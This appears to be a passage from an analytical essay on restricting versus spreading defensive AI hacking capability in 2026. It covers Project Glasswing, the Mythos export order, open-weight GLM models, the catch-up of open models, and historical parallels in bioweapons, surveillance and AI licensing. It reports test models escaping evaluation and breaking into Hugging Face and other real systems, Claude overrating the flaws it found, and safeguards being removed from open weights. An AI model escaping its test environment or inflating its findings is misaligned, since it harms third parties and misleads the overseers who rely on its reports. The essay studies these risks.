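Critics worried about AI objected to Buterin's 2023 essay on the grounds that his defences might take decades, while dangerous AI might arrive in a few years. In the timing model, T would come so early that speeding up D could not close the gap. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to the essay and responded by accepting some control, starting with making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. He would perhaps also hold owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in an attack.

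If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. Phoenix and Treder wanted a similar remote switch for nanofactories, and in both cases anyone who removed the switch would escape control. Buterin calls both of his measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. He thinks the pause would be worthwhile because people might do far more in one year of emergency effort than in decades of complacency.

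Buterin has kept to this view since. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande 2026), from May 2026, he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin 2025) answers a scenario in which an AI kills most of humanity in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. He argues that filters, ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and automatic testing could make such an easy victory for the AI much less realistic. But these defences would have to be in place by 2030, and few buildings have the lamps or the testers yet.

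## What did restricting the most capable AI hacking models prevent in 2026?

Programmers can repair software faster than a city can fit its buildings with air filters, so hacking is a good case for using control to give defenders time. By spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not sell the model openly. It gave access to about fifty organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and called the scheme Project Glasswing.

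Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains the reasoning. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like this, and other companies would soon have equally capable models. The partners were to find and repair as many flaws in their own software as they could before then. In the timing model, this means bringing D forward while holding T back.

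### Uninvited users from the first day

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through a contractor's environment. One of them worked for a contractor, and the group also had help from information leaked from another company, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The incident was therefore partly a breach and partly the work of an insider. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic ended their access when it found out.

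David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people could use the model and each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 95 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, since someone who works for a contractor starts with an advantage that most spies lack, though a state could recruit such a person.

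In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also argues that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need such tools. Each new partner helps with defence but also increases the number of people who might give an outsider access to the model.

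### The export order and GLM-5.2

By then Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days later.

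The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The United States had previously restricted exports of AI chips, but never of an AI model.

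The order completely stopped access to the models, including for the people they were meant to help. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had been signing up defenders abroad. American companies lost access as well.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, within a day. According to Lawfare, Z.ai advertised it as a model that any business could download and run without worrying about borders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models, dates the open-weight release to 16 June. Some accounts date it to 13 June because of the announcement. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) explains that on 14 June people could only use GLM-5.2 as a hosted model. Z.ai had not yet posted the weights, and its web page about the model did not load.

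A model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the order can't have led Z.ai to develop it. At most, the order hurried the announcement and gave Z.ai a sales argument. It did not delay independent development, because Z.ai didn't need Anthropic's permission.

CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker than those of American models. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same test. Stronger safeguards would have helped only on Z.ai's own service, since anyone who runs GLM-5.2's weights on their own computers can remove the safeguards.

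### A two-week delay for GLM-5.3

In August Z.ai took an approach closer to Anthropic's. It announced a better model, GLM-5.3, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

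Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in closed environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on a test of building exploits. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai ran these tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

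Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that open-weight models this skilled would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic had given a similar warning in June, before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 came out. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and feared that some would release them without safeguards against misuse. In that case, it wrote, attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable.

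The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by early September. Anthropic estimates that repairing one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks on average. Two weeks may have been enough for Z.ai's partners to deal with the worst problems in their own software, but it was far too short to repair the thousands of flaws that such models can find. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the model once the weights were public.

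### How far behind the open models were

The length of the head start that Anthropic's partners got depends on when everyone else can obtain the same skill. Nobody can measure that in advance, but several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. They usually find an older hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between their releases.

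| Measured by | Period | What they used | Lag in hacking skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models released January–September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | 70 short tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | 291 tasks, by how long they take a person | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | An index built from about fifteen tests | 6–7 months |

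The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking badly designed encryption. The easiest suit a technically minded person with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require someone with at least ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty.

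The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the alarms and human defenders an attacker would face in a well-guarded company, so success in them doesn't mean that a model could break into such a company.

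Lyptus Research measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model can no longer complete it reliably. The Decoder reports that this length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models trail the best hosted models by about the same amount of time. If both figures are right, an open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best hosted model can.

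The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen existing tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models on this combined measure. In May, Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at four months, so open-weight developers seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other things.

These estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the methods are. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weaker because it rests on AISI's comparison of its own results from two periods. AISI also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

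All four figures measure how long open-weight models took to match older hosted ones. We can't assume that matching Mythos Preview will take the same time, because it was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend for hosted models. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview thirteen or fourteen months after its announcement, in May or June 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and one large advance by an open-weight developer would bring the date forward.

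The security expert Alex Stamos supported Project Glasswing in April but expected open-weight models to catch up in only about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic's own forecast of six to twelve months means a date between December 2026 and June 2027.

The answer also depends on whether the skill in question is finding flaws or writing exploits for them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score gives him some support, since it suggests that the ability to find flaws has spread quickly. Epoch AI's estimate mainly concerns exploits. An attacker needs both skills, so an attacker whose model only finds flaws still has to write the exploits.

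### What the partners found and how much got repaired

Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had confirmed about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The partners' total comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times larger.

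The 129,000 figure counts flaws that partners found, not flaws they repaired. Some partners clearly did repair many. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks released an update with over five times the usual number of repairs. These companies own their code and pay people to maintain it, so they can act on a report the same day.

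Open-source software is harder to repair, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic has used its models to search more than a thousand open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a running count of those reported and repaired. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

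| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still waiting for repair tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. At that rate, even if Anthropic reported nothing new, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, which is far longer than any estimate of the head start.

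Flaws can be fixed only as fast as people can check and repair them. Six outside security firms check suspected flaws by hand before Anthropic reports them, and they had reviewed only 6,376 by November. The maintainers then have to write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already sorting through a large number of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

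The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent them 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that aren't real. In October it began offering scans that leave more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published 34 of the reports they received this way. They rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six as minor and hadn't yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

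Claude also tends to overrate the flaws it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as serious, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. A large number of the flaws are still serious, but totals based only on Claude's ratings are unreliable.

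Even the number of repairs is in dispute. Anthropic's list of individual flaws had only 217 marked as fixed in November, about a third of the 629 in its summary. VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the list. If some of these are flaws that other people had discovered independently, an attacker could have discovered them too. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before hearing about them from Anthropic.

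Anthropic has funded fixing software flaws as well as finding them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security work. The credits pay for more use of AI, which can write a first version of a fix, but they help less when the maintainer has only one free evening a week to check it.

### Which attacks followed

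By November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

A successful restriction would also produce low figures. If a partner repairs a flaw before any attacker learns of it, the flaw never appears in VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws. The 442 flaws are also public, often with a repair available. An attacker who had found a different flaw with AI would want to keep it secret, and a count like this would miss it. So the two attacks are good evidence that Project Glasswing did not give criminals a large supply of useful flaws, but they don't show much about what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

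A rough comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that restricting Mythos Preview to selected companies prevented less harm than Anthropic feared, at least over the first few months. That April, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking skill in both models. By June, many programmers were comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, and no obvious wave of attacks had followed GPT-5.5's release. However, GPT-5.5 may have been less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could monitor its customers and refuse requests.

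Some attackers have begun using AI they can run themselves. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The strongest evidence of future danger comes from an experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October. When Firefox's programmers repair a flaw, the repair appears in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, so attackers can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such repairs for six versions of Firefox. The model worked out what each had fixed and built a working exploit, for roughly $1,000 each time. An attacker could use such an exploit against anyone who hadn't received the update yet.

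Restricting a model also can't prevent accidents by its developer, which can happen before any customer is involved. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases, summarised in its *Security*, in which a Claude model that it was testing for hacking skill reached the internet and got into real systems. OpenAI had a similar accident when its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

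### Whether restriction hurt defenders more

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop investigators too.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit of restricting hosted models. He argues that attackers already disliked hosted models because they had to keep opening false accounts and the hosting company recorded everything they asked. If they were caught, that record would reveal their methods and targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he suggests that fear of this exposure limited attackers' use of AI until June. GLM-5.2 removed that fear because a criminal group can run the model privately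 on eight high-end chips in a warehouse.

It is also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model didn't get as far.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders have more to gain from good AI than attackers do, because defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with ordinary methods, so better AI helps them less. He would therefore sell the best hosted models widely while watching for abuse.

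Experience with weaker public models supports part of this. Businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks on sale. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired from Anthropic's reports by November. The comparison is uneven because the businesses were working on their own code, but it suggests that getting a good model to the people who can make repairs matters more than giving a slightly better one to a few.

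Monitoring deters attackers less than Saxe implies. Anthropic keeps catching criminals who use its hosted models, although its records can't show how many others stayed away. In June Saxe called GLM-5.2 an emergency because people could use it unseen, but about two weeks later he wrote that the sky was not falling and urged American companies to release stronger open-weight models of their own. He accepts that this would help attackers work out of sight, but he thinks it would be worse if most of the democratic world ran its computers with models that the Chinese government could influence. That argument is about dependence on China and gives no reason to think that more open-weight models would reduce hacking.

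Anthropic has moved some way towards Saxe's position on hosted models. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, and in October it set up three levels of access for security workers it has vetted. It tested the levels with 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. For ordinary customers, the filters blocked every task at the first request. At the lowest level of special access, meant for work such as investigating attacks, they blocked 46. At the next level, for people with permission to attack a client's systems as a test, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as without any safeguards.

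A scheme like this suits hacking better than a list of fifty companies, because it can give a hospital's security team what it needs without giving it everything. It still depends on checking people well, because a criminal who gets into the second level has the model at full strength until Anthropic notices.

### What export rules can still reach

The June order could shut down Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. No similar order could have shut down GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export rules can still reduce the danger from open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints".

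Once a model's weights are published, no one can withhold them. An American rule can bind an American company before then, but Z.ai is in China and chose its two-week period itself. The law is uncertain even for American companies, because letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not count as exporting it. A rule like the June one also creates dangers by letting a government decide who may use a commercial product.

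Chips are a better chokepoint, since few companies can make the best ones and an exporter can count them. A government that limits chip sales may delay the training of a new leading model, which takes a large data centre, but it would have more trouble stopping people from running an existing one. Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2 takes eight chips, which would be very hard to keep from a determined attacker.

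Many criminals won't want to buy even eight. Saxe expects a black market in which people run open-weight models without safeguards and rent out access, as booters rent out attacks on websites. Such a service would need customers, payments and a place to keep its computers. The police could find and close some of these services, as they have with booters, but anyone who still had the weights could open another.

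## What new dangers does each strategy create?

The export order of June 2026 let one government department take a product away from everyone within hours. Central control like this can protect people, but whoever has it can misuse it or have an accident with the technology they are guarding. Redirection also creates dangers, because protective work often needs the same skills and materials as the hazard.

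### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to be one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. The army also ran its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if war had come.

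In April 1979 anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory on one Monday that April. Livestock had died further along the same line.

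The West learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it. When nobody can check a ban, each side has a reason to suspect the other and an excuse to break the ban.

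The usual remedy is outside inspection. Members of the convention negotiated over inspections from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that inspectors would miss violations and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence work. So nobody has tried routine inspections under the convention.

The closest test was in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors with unusually wide powers took four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. Part of their evidence was that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Chemical weapons do have a treaty with inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that governments had declared, but Syria had kept some of its weapons back. Inspectors seem to find hidden weapons slowly,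 if at all, even though they can check declared ones well.

### Accidents behind closed doors

Even an honest controller can misunderstand the technology it controls. In 1954 American scientists expected a secret hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted when they had assumed it would not. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

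On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants defenders to have broad access to AI. He concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company's business depends on people sharing models. Wider access would help victims respond to an attack, but it wouldn't stop the next test from going wrong. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) addresses the cause more directly by calling for safeguards on risky uses inside companies as well as on public releases.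 That remedy has had little testing. The federal government's review of new models is voluntary and mostly concerns the weeks before a release, by which time a developer may already have run its most dangerous tests.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

If a method as simple as "easy nukes" became public, a government could not rely on restricting scarce materials or threatening punishment to prevent attacks. Bostrom argues that the police would have to stop each attacker during the preparations, which would require watching everybody.

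Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and reports it to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income. The surveillance would have to cover every country, since one government that refused to watch its citizens could leave everyone else exposed. He therefore thinks some technologies would also require much stronger global government.

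Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom suggests that a society could build the system in advance and hardly use it, though he does not say that anyone should. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny.

The system would have to be extremely accurate. If the police stopped 99 per cent of the roughly 8,000 attackers that Bostrom's guess implies, 80 would still get through. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker.

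Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the proposal as the most dramatic example of where uncritical faith in security can lead. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post with admittedly tentative arguments, raises the concern that a tyranny with these tools might become permanent, because people could hardly organise against it if officials heard everything they said.

Ćirković thinks tyranny would also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance stopped half of all attackers, repression would cancel the benefit by doubling their number, but if surveillance stopped 99 per cent, repression would have to multiply their number a hundredfold. A character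 in a novel can't show how large the effect would be, so this is a weaker objection than the danger from the government itself. Ćirković proposes resisting totalitarian movements and helping people leave them, which would be worth doing anyway.

Bostrom proposes dividing authority, so that the system would work only if several independent bodies agreed, and showing officials only what they need. The United States has tried a modest version of this since 1978, when Congress created a secret court to approve the surveillance of suspected foreign agents. By the end of 2012 the court had approved about 34,000 requests and refused 11. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to watch one man, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges normally heard only from the government, so they had little chance of noticing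 such problems. The low number of refusals may therefore not mean that the requests were sound.

### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

A government can gain a lot of power over a technology without passing a law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models these are, using classified tests of hacking skill. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the government helps to choose those partners. These provisions may not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

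Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as a de facto licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. He makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the government had reportedly approved a wider launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do.

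The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, used the same description as early as June, calling the order an involuntary licensing system. An article in Just Security makes the opposite complaint, that the review is a good starting point but too weak because nobody has to take part. Both complaints could be right, since informal pressure may restrain a cautious company but fail to stop a reckless one. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reason not to after what had happened to Anthropic.

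Outsiders can't tell much, because the government has not published the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

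Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to the best models before an election, or holding back a company that competes with his family's investments. He gives no evidence that either has happened, and he concedes that the export order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court when the order came, so outsiders had some reason to wonder about the motive. In May, Loesel (2026) had warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that later administrations could use even a well-meant chokepoint for political ends.

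Conner would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, as long as they had to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress could overrule it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would add free speech protections, even though it isn't clear that weights count as speech. No president has yet used a power over AI models subject to all of these limits.

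Time limits have already been tried on surveillance powers. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until 2020. The expiry date made Congress reconsider the powers, but few of them ended.

### Anthrax from a defence laboratory

Redirection can give dangerous material to the people meant to protect others from it. The anthrax letters of 2001, which went to American news organisations and two senators, infected 22 people. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which vaccine researchers used widely.

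FBI investigators picked out four mutations in the spores and looked for them in more than a thousand laboratory samples. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask at Fort Detrick, an Army research centre in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the attacks, kept the flask. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for about twenty years and helped the FBI examine the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

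The National Research Council committee that questioned the scientific evidence agreed that it was consistent with the flask being the source of the spores in the letters. But whoever sent the letters must have grown at least one more batch of spores, and the same mutations could have arisen separately in another laboratory's stock. The committee did not judge the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unusual late nights in the laboratory. The FBI had also spent years investigating a different suspect, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government settled for $5.8 million.

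If the FBI was right, a programme to protect soldiers from anthrax gave the attacker his skills, his starting material and a place to work. The government responded to the letters by paying for much more biodefence research. By 2008 nearly 15,000 Americans had approval to work with the most dangerous organisms and toxins. The risk that one of them becomes an attacker grows with their number. If, for example, one approved person in 100,000 became an attacker each year, a workforce of 1,500 would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of producing an attacker in a year, and a workforce of 15,000 about 14 per cent.

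Defenders of this research propose stricter vetting and closer supervision. Vetting has clearly failed at least once. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that Ivins's medical history should have kept him away from anthrax. The Army has tightened its checks since then, but vetting doesn't prevent accidents. For about a decade, the Pentagon's laboratory at Dugway, Utah, sent other laboratories live anthrax that it believed radiation had killed. Nobody fell ill, but the Pentagon didn't discover the mistake until 2015.

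Keeping fewer stocks is another remedy. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both every two years. In 2014 workers clearing a government storeroom in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox, at least two of which still held live virus. Limiting the virus to two official stores makes theft easier to guard against, but inspectors can't check a store that its owner has forgotten.

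### Moving people towards a new hazard

Redirection can also spread the skills it was meant to turn to harmless uses. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed turning nuclear technology towards medicine, farming and electricity. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. It also supplied heavy water for the Canadian-supplied reactor whose plutonium India used in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

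Researchers disagree about how often peaceful nuclear help leads to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving more of it were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, partly because other governments watched them closely and could threaten sanctions. Some countries may also have asked for peaceful help because they already wanted weapons, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was.

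The main technical remedy has been to convert or close research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium. Since 1978 the United States and its partners have done this with roughly a hundred reactors, many of them exported as part of peaceful programmes. Most converted reactors can do the same research with fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. These changes remove some of the dangerous material, but the people Atoms for Peace trained still have their knowledge.

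In 1999 congressional auditors found that some of the American grant money for Soviet weapons scientists had gone to people still working on Russian weapons.

A newer example comes from AI research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked mainly on safety, published a way to train AI systems to do what people intended, using people's judgements about which of two results was better. The method also made chatbots much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which set off a race among AI companies. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind the work, partly because it is hard to study more difficult safety problems before solving the basic ones. Other companies would probably have found the method before long, so publishing it may have brought the race forward only a little. Some safety researchers would publish less of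 the work that also makes AI more capable, but nobody has measured how much time that would gain.

### False assurance from an outlet

A successful outlet may lead an owner to spend less on security, because the fall in attempts is easy to see but the people who ignore the outlet are not. In the earlier invented example, diverting nine-tenths of the attempts cut the average number of breaches only from 1.00 to 0.91. If lower spending made each remaining attempt 10 per cent more likely to succeed, the average would return to about 1.00 (0.91 × 1.1).

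A company can also use an outlet to hide a breach. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, as if they had been helpful researchers, and kept the theft quiet for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

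The remedy for false assurance is to hire independent testers to attack the system and count how often they succeed, instead of counting how many people join the outlet. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that normal use doesn't. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got fake weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, at airport checkpoints that millions of passengers had used without incident. The agency retrained its staff, but testers in 2017 reportedly still got through most of the time.
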